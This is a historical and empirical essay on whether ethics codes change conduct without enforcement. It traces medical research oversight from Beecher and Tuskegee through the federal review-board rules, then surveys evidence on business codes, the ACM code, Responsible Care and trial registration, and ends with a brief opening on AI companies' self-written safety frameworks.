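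He also made a better estimate, which gets less attention. He read 100 consecutive articles from 1964 in what he called "an excellent journal", and *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* reports that he found serious ethical concerns in 12. Because the articles were consecutive, he could not choose the worst. But the sample came from one journal in one year, and he alone decided which articles to count, with strong views on the subject. Even if he was wrong about most of the 12, the journal was regularly printing experiments that should have worried its editors.

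The historian David Rothman, quoted in the medical magazine Proto (2011), wrote that Beecher's most controversial conclusion was that these practices "represented the mainstream of science". The 22 examples support part of that claim. They came from leading medical schools, hospitals and government agencies, so they show that an investigator could do such things and keep a respectable position, but they can't show that the typical investigator did them. ACHRE's findings about everyday practice are better evidence of what was typical.

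### The responsible investigator

Beecher thought informed consent was an important goal, but that an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator" was a "more reliable safeguard". He did not conclude that researchers needed stricter rules. He had held similar views for years. ACHRE notes that in 1961 he objected when the Army wanted to apply its consent requirements to contract research. He preferred the Declaration of Helsinki to the Nuremberg Code, which he found rigid and legalistic. Harkness and colleagues say he did not favour review committees either.

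Beecher had good reasons to distrust codes. In his 1965 talk he attacked the "naive assumption" in the Nuremberg Code that consent was readily available. Patients trust their doctors and may agree to something they barely understand, so a careless researcher can collect signatures without protecting anyone. The Willowbrook parents had given their permission, and Sergeant Stanley had volunteered. Many of the experiments he described also took place after the AMA and the Nuremberg judges had published their rules.

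But his examples are equally strong evidence against relying on the investigator. The people who ran these experiments were respected researchers, and most of their colleagues would presumably have called them intelligent and responsible. Cancer researchers chose Southam as their president after the state had found him guilty of fraud. If Beecher meant that a truly responsible investigator would not have run these experiments, he was right by definition, but a hospital could not use that definition to decide in advance whom to trust.

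Beecher's own career raises the same problem. He had thought hard about what investigators owed their subjects, and he admitted in the 1965 talk that past work in his laboratory "could have been criticized." But Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017) reports that he never publicly acknowledged the research on people that he had done for the CIA in the 1950s.

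Beecher made one proposal that relied on someone other than the investigator. He argued that journals should refuse to publish improperly obtained data, however valuable it was. Researchers need to publish, so a refusal would have mattered to them. An editor would have come too late to help the subjects of that experiment, and would have seen only what the researchers chose to report. But an editor could at least have asked about consent, which 48 of Beecher's 50 examples did not mention.

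Shannon looked at many of the same problems and came to the opposite view, telling the advisory council in September 1965 that a doctor seeking new knowledge, and not just treating his patient, might be unable to judge his own experiment objectively. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's article appeared, the Public Health Service made review by the investigator's colleagues a condition of its grants.

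## 1966 to 1981: ethics review becomes a condition of funding, then law

On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would stop funding research on people unless a committee at the investigator's institution reviewed it first. The service enforced an old principle, rather than a new ethical code, by making it a condition of funding, much as the AEC had made its dose limits a condition of supplying isotopes. Few universities could ignore the requirement, since the NIH alone supplied about half of all federal support for medical research.

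### The funding rule

*Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) required the committees to judge the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. Members had to be colleagues of the investigator with no vested interest in the project. The institution had to keep written records of the committee's decisions and documentary evidence of consent.

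At first each application had to describe the committee. In July Stewart let institutions instead send a single signed promise, called an "assurance", that covered all their projects and described their committee and procedures. After 1 November the service would not consider an institution's application for research on people unless the institution had an approved assurance. In December Stewart made clear that the rule also covered the social sciences, although a study using only questionnaires might not need fully informed consent.

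The service deliberately left ethics review to the institutions, so the people who decided whether an experiment was ethical worked for the institution that wanted the grant. Frankel quotes Eugene Confrey, an NIH official, who thought the government could not watch over tens of thousands of grants and contracts and doubted it would be proper to try. The service had no equivalent of the AEC's federal subcommittee. Its scientific panels could object to a dangerous project, but their main job was to pick good science.

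Shannon, the NIH director, told Frankel that opposition was minimal and that American science was ready for such regulation. Some social psychologists did object, because their experiments depended on deceiving people. In March 1967, as a concession to institutions that found it bothersome, the service stopped requiring confirmation that a committee had reviewed or would review each application. It then relied on institutions' general promises until May 1969, when it restored the requirement after a task force decided that officials needed proof that an institution had at least noticed when a project involved human subjects.

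### What the government could do to an institution

In 1971 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the service's parent, extended the policy to all its grants and contracts for work that might put people at risk. Under the guide it published that December, university administrators could not overrule a committee that rejected a project (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1971). Researchers had to use a full written consent form, or explain the study aloud from a summary the committee had approved, with a witness present. A committee could relax these requirements only if the risk was minimal and ordinary consent would ruin an important study.

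The department's rules gave it much less information than they gave the committees. The guide stated, "No routine reports to DHEW are required." If someone raised a concern, officials could write to the institution or visit it. The Secretary could end a grant and could also question whether the institution should receive any more money for research on people, even if the failure had occurred in a project the department had not funded. For a medical school, this would have been about as serious as the loss of isotopes that the AEC had threatened Tracerlab with in 1949. But the AEC had known what Tracerlab did, whereas the department would normally learn of a failure only if somebody reported it.

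Officials visited some randomly chosen institutions and found that compliance varied widely, according to ACHRE's history of the policy. Some researchers refused to cooperate, and some administrators were indifferent. *Final Report on Charge III* (Katz, Brown and colleagues, 1973), a federal review, cites an interview that Donald Chalkley, the official who ran the policy, gave to the journalist Jessica Mitford. He told her that the department did not keep a list of the prisons where it paid for research, and he answered "None, to date" when asked whether it had ever taken action to enforce its rules in a prison.

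### Two studies of the committees at work

The sociologist Bernard Barber, with Lally and other colleagues, carried out the first large study of how researchers were responding, published as *Research on Human Subjects* (1973). It combined a survey of a nationally representative sample of research institutions with a study of 350 researchers who experimented on people. Barber and his colleagues asked biomedical researchers about their standards and their own behaviour, and sorted the answers into "strict" and "permissive" patterns.

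Katz and colleagues report that about 85 percent of the committees in the survey reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, including projects without federal money, which the 1966 rule did not require them to review. NIH officials had hoped that a single assurance for the whole institution would encourage this broader review. Apparently they were right, though a university may simply have found one procedure easier to run than two. At the other 15 percent of institutions, some clinical research went ahead without review. More than a third of these institutions were medical schools, which do much of the research on patients.

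The researchers' answers were less reassuring. Barber and his colleagues concluded that most researchers seemed to have high ethical standards and live up to them, but that "a significant minority may not". Studies with high risks relative to the benefit for the subjects were almost twice as likely as more favourable ones to rely mainly on ward and clinic patients, who were generally poorer than private patients. The researchers were describing their own work and had reason to make it sound better than it was, so this is fairly strong evidence that the committees had not solved the problem.

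In 1975 another sociologist, Bradford Gray, published a study that relied on the subjects' accounts instead. He interviewed 51 women who had taken part in a trial of a drug for inducing labour at a university hospital. A committee had approved the trial, and all 51 had signed a consent form. Twenty of them learned from Gray's interview that they had been in a research study.

A trial at one hospital can't show how often this happened elsewhere, and women about to give birth are probably less able than most people to read a form carefully. But Gray's result shows that a signature proves little about what a patient understood. The study also weakens an excuse for the earlier neglect of consent, that an outsider cannot check a private conversation between doctor and patient. Gray checked by asking the patients what they had understood, and a review committee could have done the same with a few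 subjects from each study.

### Tuskegee

When Stewart issued his rule, the Public Health Service was still running the Tuskegee syphilis study, which it had begun in 1932. Penicillin had been the standard treatment for syphilis for well over a decade, but the service's doctors withheld it from the men in the study to keep observing the disease.

In November 1966 Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the service in San Francisco, wrote to the head of its venereal disease division to object to the study on moral grounds. The service called him to a meeting in Atlanta, where John Cutler, who had led the Guatemala experiments, berated him. Buxtun left the service to study law. In November 1968 he wrote again, pointing out that all the subjects were Black and warning how this would look to the public.

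In February 1969 the service put the question to a panel made up mostly of doctors. One member argued strongly for treating the men, but the others disagreed and the panel let the study continue. The service then won the support of the local doctors' society, but it did not ask the subjects.

Buxtun's letters are the usual explanation for this meeting. Katz and colleagues write that the study's investigators requested it, and that it did not result from the service's review policy. Both accounts may be right, since the officials responsible for the study had received the letters. Katz and colleagues found only an unofficial summary of the discussion and could not tell from it why the panel had approved the study.

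The 1966 rule did not apply to Tuskegee, because it covered only outside institutions that received grants. Stewart extended committee review to the service's own research in October 1967, according to documents cited by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. But he did not require the service's committees to review projects again after approving them, although outside institutions had to. No committee reviewed the Tuskegee study until 1969, and nobody reviewed it again until it had become a scandal.

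This gap in coverage only partly explains why the study continued. A panel considered the study in 1969, with the objections already on record, and approved it. The service had chosen the panel and was also running the experiment, so the review lacked the independence that the service demanded of universities.

Buxtun's complaints inside the service had achieved nothing in six years when he took the story to the Associated Press. On 26 July 1972 the *New York Times* printed Jean Heller's report on its front page. The service ended the study that November, less than four months after the report, and, according to the Institute of Medicine, offered the survivors antibiotics.

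### The verdict on the existing rules

The department appointed an outside panel to investigate and judge the study, and to say whether the current rules protected research subjects. Jay Katz chaired the group that answered the question about the rules. Katz and colleagues called committee review an important advance and wanted to keep it, but they found serious defects in the system.

They tested the rules by imagining that a committee had applied them to Tuskegee. The committee would have had to weigh the men's risks against "the importance of the knowledge to be gained", but the rules did not explain how. The rules also did not settle when penicillin had become an "established and accepted" treatment, or whether doctors should have recruited poor men with little schooling. Each committee had to work out its own answers, and because none published its decisions, the committees could not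 learn from one another.

Katz and colleagues wrote that researchers too often obtained consent "in form alone". They were astonished that the 1971 guide allowed a committee to accept consent given after the experiment. They also thought committees were too busy with new proposals to follow up on old ones.

Enforcement depended on the NIH's Division of Research Grants, whose staff were "probably the last persons to hear of any infractions". Committees did not have to report violations to the department, and the department had not worked out which violations deserved which penalties. Its only sanction was to cut off funding, which was so drastic that officials were unlikely to use it over a poor consent form.

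Katz and colleagues wanted Congress to create a National Human Investigation Board with authority over all federally supported research on people. The board would write detailed rules, publish important decisions and set up compensation for injured subjects. They insisted that it be independent of the department, because they did not expect the department to judge its own experiments as strictly as other people's. Senator Hubert Humphrey had already introduced a bill for a different board, which would have reviewed every federally funded medical experiment in advance and gone to court to stop any that broke its guidelines.

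Congress did not create either board. The department kept its system of local committees and gave it the force of regulation.

### The regulations of 1974

The department issued its regulations on 30 May 1974. Research on people under its grants and contracts could not begin until an institutional review board (IRB) had approved it. A board needed at least five members of varied backgrounds. They could not all work for the institution or all belong to one profession, and nobody could vote on a project in which they had a conflict of interest. For a project that put subjects at risk, the board had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the researchers would obtain "legally effective informed consent". It also had to check on the project at intervals after approving it.

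On 12 July the National Research Act made the boards a statutory requirement for any institution applying for a grant under the Public Health Service's funding law. The Act also created a temporary National Commission to study research ethics and recommend rules.

Some groups, including children and prisoners, still had little extra protection. *Protection of Human Subjects* (1973), a draft from the National Institutes of Health, had acknowledged that existing policy was inadequate for children and others who could not give valid consent, and had proposed asking children aged seven or older for their own agreement. But the department did not issue special rules for prisoners until 1978, or for children until 1983.

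The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), which contains the National Commission's report on the boards, describes how enforcement worked. A small NIH office approved each institution's assurance. It checked whether the board's members were diverse enough and whether its procedures for meetings, records and monitoring were adequate, and it could demand changes. By August 1977 it had approved general assurances from 534 institutions. Its staff made 30 to 40 visits a year, usually while negotiating an assurance. At that rate, visiting every institution once would have taken between 13 and 18 years.

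The office did not require researchers to submit consent forms, and its director discouraged them from sending any because he did not have enough staff to assess them. If an institution broke the 1974 regulations, the department could end a grant or hold the violation against the institution's later applications. By the time the commission reported in September 1978, the department had never ended a grant for this reason.

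A penalty can be strong even if it is never used, as the Tracerlab case showed. The department did use its control of money in another way, by withholding grants until an institution had set up an acceptable board. But this gave it power over the parts of the system described in applications, such as who sat on a board and how often the board planned to meet. The department still knew little about what doctors told patients.

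### The Belmont Report and the revision of 1981

The National Commission also wrote the Belmont Report, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published as *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for the Protection of Human Subjects of Research* (1978). It sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent and to protect people who cannot decide for themselves. Beneficence requires them to limit harm and weigh it against the benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, and not to use poor or confined people because they are easy to recruit.

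The Nuremberg Code had not dealt with this kind of fairness, though unfairness was one of the most obvious wrongs at Tuskegee. The Belmont Report created no inspectors or penalties, but when the department published it in the *Federal Register* in April 1979, hundreds of boards already had to make decisions about real projects.

In January 1981 the department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, revised its regulations. They now covered the department's own research as well as the research it funded, which closed the gap that had left Tuskegee under looser rules. Boards had to review each continuing project at least once a year. They could send someone to observe the research or the consent conversation, and could suspend a study that broke their conditions. Institutions also had to report serious or continuing violations to the Secretary, which had not been required when Katz and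 colleagues examined the system.

The department relaxed other requirements. It exempted most research that used only interviews, surveys or educational tests, and allowed a single board member to approve some minimal-risk studies. It also stopped requiring boards to review research that the department did not fund.

The Food and Drug Administration issued matching rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever paid for them. If a company ran a trial without a board's approval, the agency could refuse to consider the results when deciding whether to allow the product to be sold. Beecher had wanted journals to reject improperly obtained data, and the FDA could now impose a similar penalty on companies, which had far more money at stake.

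### What the boards changed

The best measurements come from the first year under the 1974 regulations. The National Commission hired the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to study 61 institutions, a random sample of the more than 420 that had general assurances. The survey covered projects that boards reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. Interviewers spoke to about 3,900 people, including more than 800 board members and others who knew the boards well, and almost 1,000 subjects or people who had consented on their behalf. Most of the rest were researchers whose proposals had gone to a board.

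According to results published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the average board handled 43 proposals a year and spent almost an hour of meeting time on each. Boards required changes or asked for more information on more than half of all proposals. They required changes to consent in a quarter of proposals. They changed the scientific design, the choice of subjects, the risks, and the protection of confidentiality in only 3 to 4 percent of proposals each.

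The boards also differed greatly. At 14 percent of them, researchers reported changes to every proposal, while at 22 percent, no more than a third of the researchers reported any. Some institutions may have received better proposals than others, but a difference this large suggests that boards could hold similar projects to very different standards.

The survey team then checked the consent forms for six elements: the purpose of the research, the procedures, the risks, the benefits, the right to withdraw and an offer to answer questions. Only 18 percent of the forms were complete or nearly complete. The table gives some of the other results.

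| Feature of the consent forms | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the purpose of the research | 23 percent |
| Did not mention risk | 30 percent |
| Did not mention whether subjects would benefit | 45 percent |
| Did not make clear that the project was research, among projects with an "experimental" element | About 60 percent |
| Used language as simple as *Time* magazine's | No more than 15 percent |

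Boards had approved all these forms. The team compared the versions researchers submitted with the versions boards approved to see whether review had improved them. On average, the approved forms were no more complete and no easier to read, even when the board had required changes. Boards were also no more likely to send back the worse forms than the better ones.

Board members almost never looked beyond the consent form. In fewer than 1 percent of studies, they changed who asked for consent, when or where the conversation took place, or whether a witness was present. A little over a third of the boards had ever sent someone to observe a project, although a quarter had learned in the previous year of research that had skipped review or differed substantially from the approved plan.

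One in ten of the subjects or their representatives had not understood that the project was research. This is much lower than the 20 out of 51 in Gray's study, but the figures are not comparable because the survey team could reach only people whose researchers had agreed to write to them and who had then returned a postcard. Subjects who did not know they were in a study were probably less likely to return it, so the true proportion may well have been higher.

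The survey found no evidence that researchers disproportionately chose people with low incomes for risky projects, whereas Barber and his colleagues had found ward and clinic patients concentrated in the least favourable projects. Selection may have become fairer after Tuskegee, but Barber's result came from only two institutions, and the survey relied on researchers' own estimates of both risk and income.

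Ninety-nine percent of biomedical researchers said that review had protected subjects at least to some extent, although 43 percent also said it had impeded research. Their agreement is poor evidence that review protected subjects, because the same boards were approving consent forms that left out the risks.

### Was the change already under way?

A sceptic can argue that the government only wrote down what good institutions were already doing. The NIH had reviewed experiments at its own hospital since 1953, and the AEC had required isotope committees since the 1940s. Frankel found that pressure for a rule was strong inside the Public Health Service before Beecher published his article. When Congress required review boards in 1974, most of the institutions affected had been running them for years.

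This argument is good for the 1974 Act, which probably created few new boards, but much weaker for the 1966 rule, which was the reason many of those boards existed. The Institute of Medicine notes that the NIH had previously asked institutions to protect research subjects, but few had set up a system to do so by the 1960s. The Boston University survey of 1962 found written procedures in only a few medical departments. By 1973 more than 700 institutions had set up committees to meet the federal requirements, according to Katz and colleagues.

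Other things happened during those years, including the publicity about Southam's cancer injections and Beecher's article, and some institutions would no doubt have set up committees without being told to. But earlier requests from the same agency had persuaded few institutions, so opinion alone is unlikely to explain why hundreds of them set up committees with such similar procedures within seven years.

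### Was it only paper?

The consent forms are the best evidence for the charge of paper compliance. The government demanded committees and documents, and it got them.

Later critics added that the paperwork kept growing. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) describes how, since the late 1990s, boards have required scholars in the humanities and social sciences to take ethics courses and get approval before they observe or survey people. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a study of treatment for drug abuse that needed approval from nine boards. Getting those approvals took nearly eighteen months and 17 percent of the research budget. The researchers said that the changes the boards demanded had no discernible effect on the protection of their subjects. There may have been little danger to remove, because the study was observational, but that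 makes the expense harder to defend.

Comparing a consent form before and after review misses changes made in anticipation of review. A researcher who knows that a board will read his plan may leave out a procedure he expects it to reject, or explain the risks more fully from the start. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare reported that the boards that most often asked for changes to consent forms approved the most complete forms, but those forms had already been more complete when researchers submitted them. The researchers may have learned what their board wanted, or more careful institutions may have had both stricter boards and better researchers. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

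If boards changed the risks in only 3 percent of projects, that was still a large number of experiments across the country, and some of those changes may have prevented injuries, though nobody knows how many. A presidential commission that tried to count injuries to research subjects, in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects; Compensating for Research Injuries* (1982), credited federal rules and researchers' own consciences with having "done much to protect research subjects". But it found too little data to say how many people research was injuring, and warned against treating missing data as proof that there were no injuries. In December 1981, almost sixteen years after the government began requiring committee review, the commission had recommended that federally funded investigators report each year how many subjects they had studied and how many had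 been hurt.

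## 1989 to 2026: measured effects of codes in business, computing and clinical trials

Nobody can use a control group to test how the Nuremberg Code affected American doctors after 1947, but researchers in other fields have come closer to a controlled test. They have compared companies with and without codes, shown a code to some people and not to others, and tracked factories' pollution after their owners signed up to one. Their results mostly support the lesson of the medical record, that a rule changes little if nobody enforces it. They also give some reason to doubt that an outside inspector is enough.

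### Company codes

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether company codes work. About 35 percent of the studies found that codes worked, 16 percent found a weak effect, 33 percent found no significant effect and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. Kaptein had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so he had no obvious reason to understate the evidence in their favor.

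This count is a poor guide to how much a typical code achieves, because a small classroom exercise counts as much as a survey of thousands of employees. Kaptein and Schwartz's explanation of why the studies disagree is more useful. Some researchers called a code effective if it reduced fraud, others if it improved the company's reputation. In 61 percent of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions rather than observing conduct, and questionnaires generally gave more favorable results than other methods. One researcher approached 650 companies and asked a single person at each whether its own code helped to ensure sound conduct, and the answers were, unsurprisingly, positive.

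Only four of the studies used fairly objective data. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews looked at 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against them between 1973 and 1980. She found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because a company in legal trouble has a good reason to write a code, which would make codes look ineffective or even harmful. At Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, Kaptein and a co-author found that damage to company vehicles fell by 25 percent in the six months after a new code took effect. Conduct changed, but the study covered only one organisation, had no comparison group, and may have ended before the initial enthusiasm wore off.

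*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis of about three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. It pooled the size of the effect in each study instead of simply counting results, and it separated having a code from enforcing it. Having a code made no detectable difference after allowing for other features of the workplace. People who said their organisation enforced its code strongly made fewer unethical choices.

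This finding fits the history well, but *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of how conscientious people respond to enforcement, points out that it rests on a limited number of studies. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to enforce their codes and to hire people who would have behaved well anyway.

Other research is more favourable to codes. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a University of Maryland dissertation that also pooled earlier studies, found that codes had a significant positive effect on decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. The results in Kaptein's *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) fall in between. A code alone explained very little of the unethical behaviour that people observed. When he added the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers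 built it into their work, the model explained 32 percent. He also identified conditions in which a code made things worse. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a code on its own does a little good or none, but they disagree much less about whether it needs support.

### Software developers and the ACM code

Random assignment removes the problem that companies choose whether to have a code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers recruited for having at least five years' experience.

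Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer and then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

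The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. In one situation, a developer could keep working at home by downloading company data to a personal hard drive. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to do this, compared with six of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a question about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one particular answer, compared with 59 percent of those who had not. With about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but it could also be real. Participants also only said what they would do, without a deadline or a manager waiting for the software.

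The control group had also been told that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text added to a general appeal. Some evidence suggests that the appeal itself can work. Kaptein and Schwartz describe an older experiment by Hegarty and Sims, in which 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks. Those who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour made fewer unethical decisions than those whose letter didn't mention ethics. In another exercise with students, codes seemed to make a difference only if they came with sanctions. People may pay more attention to what they think their boss wants or will punish than to a code's wording.

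Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew beforehand that the ACM had a code. Similarly, most American doctors in 1946 probably missed the AMA's new rules. Better publicity might not have changed what the doctors did. McNamara and colleagues showed people the rule immediately before they made the decision, which is about as good as publicity can get, and could not detect any change.

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write software to cheat a test, a significant difference from the other students. McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their own decisions connect to famous cases. But the students were not randomly assigned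 to follow the news, and those who did may already have cared more about the subject.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Companies that joined promised to change what came out of their factories, which is much easier to measure than their intentions. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public didn't distinguish much between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

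According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the programme required every member of the association to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up these practices but set no targets for results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

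The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This restraint came partly from timidity and partly from competition law, which often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories already had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The figures covered both members and non-members, starting in 1987, before the programme existed. King and Lenox used data up to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this counted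 as dirty for its kind. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

Companies in the programme tended to pollute more, relative to similar companies, than those outside it. They did not improve faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. In a stricter model that controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect.

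The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the non-members began improving faster, while the members kept improving at about the same rate as before. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen emissions fall under a new code and could easily have credited the code.

The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The comparison also measured only emissions, although the codes covered other things, such as transport and emergency planning. The stricter model had little data because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

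Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that companies choose whether to join, which could bias the result in either direction. A company might join because it found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, or because it was going to reduce it anyway and wanted the credit. But a company joins as a whole, so in their example, pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the programme without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They therefore used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would be a member, and estimated the effect of membership from that prediction.

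In an early version of the study, members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants outside the programme. The final version covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The estimate would also be wrong if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. Even so, neither team found any sign that the programme had reduced pollution, though they handled self-selection quite differently.

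King and Lenox suggest that membership in an environmental programme can work as a "smoke screen", which could lead a company to pollute more. If customers, campaigners and regulators can't tell members apart, the worst members escape some of the pressure they would otherwise face. On this account, a code without enforcement can be worse than no code, because it may weaken outside pressure that had been working.

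### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The industry took some steps in this direction. Yosie, the programme's vice president, replied to Lenox's research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, October 2002). He said that the industry had replaced its old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members had to have outside certification.

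Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the new requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. Sparse data is less likely to explain the emissions result, because plants report emissions every year.

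These results suggest that an outside check is not enough by itself, even though the AEC's isotope programme might imply that it is. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of outsider examined different things. The AEC's reviewers examined the dose itself and could refuse to ship the isotope. An auditor who certifies a management system can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste and someone in charge of it without finding out whether waste has fallen. Federal officials had the same problem with review boards in the 1970s, when they knew who sat on each board but not what doctors told patients.

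The nuclear power industry is a more encouraging case. Joseph Rees, who studied the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It was also an industry body, but it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason for the improvement.

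### Medical journals and an unenforced law

Medical journal editors had no legal power over researchers, but they controlled publication. In 1966 Beecher had called on journals to refuse improperly obtained data. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA*, applied this power to selective publication. Drug companies and researchers could publish the trials that came out well and withhold the rest, which gave doctors too favourable a picture of a treatment. The editors announced that they would not publish a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had entered it in a public register before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September 2005.

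In 1997 Congress called for a public register of trials in serious diseases, and in 2000 the government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered trials in May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73 percent in less than five months. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another cause for such a jump around the editors' deadline.

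The rule was well designed for a body with no legal authority. Researchers had to register before they started, and an editor could check for a registration number in minutes, but the rule depended on someone doing so. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials from three medical specialties, published in leading journals in 2008. Only 45.5 percent were properly registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clearly stated main outcome. For 27.6 percent, the published article gave no sign of registration. Even among the properly registered trials, 31 percent showed a discrepancy between the main outcome in the register and the one in the article. The journals quickly got researchers to register trials but did less to make them stick to what they had registered, which an editor could check only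 by comparing the register entry with the article line by line.

Congress went further in 2007 by requiring the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion, whether or not a journal published them. The FDA could seek fines of up to $10,000 a day and the NIH could withhold grant money, which on paper were far stronger penalties than any a journal editor could impose.

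In *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Sponsors reported results within a year for 13.4 percent of these trials, and had done so for 38.3 percent by September 2013. Companies reported on time for 17 percent of their trials. The rate was 8.1 percent for trials funded by the NIH, which could have made reporting a condition of the next grant. True compliance was probably somewhat higher, because some sponsors had legitimate grounds for delay and Anderson and colleagues had to infer from the register which trials the law applied to.

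New regulations in 2017 made the duty clearer. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9 percent of them on time and 63.8 percent in total, including late reports. The two studies selected trials differently, so the improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, but some of it is probably real. It came before the FDA had fined anyone, so a clear legal duty can evidently change some conduct without a penalty, perhaps because company lawyers read regulations. More than a third of the results due were still missing.

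Enforcement does not explain the whole difference, because the editors had the easier rule to enforce. A researcher can register a trial in an afternoon, while hopes for it are still high. Reporting the results takes much longer, and they may disappoint or embarrass the sponsor. But the government chose to write the harder rule and gave two agencies the means to enforce it. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law.

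## 2023 to 2026: what AI companies have promised and how the promises can be changed

AI companies wrote their safety frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, whereas the sponsors who missed the deadline for reporting trial results could not rewrite the law. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and was on its ninth version by July 2026. Some changes tightened the rules and others loosened them. In February 2026 the company gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

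### One threshold, step by step

The companies build their frameworks around capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which a company has to add safeguards or stop. Someone inside the company decides from test results whether a model has reached a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough.

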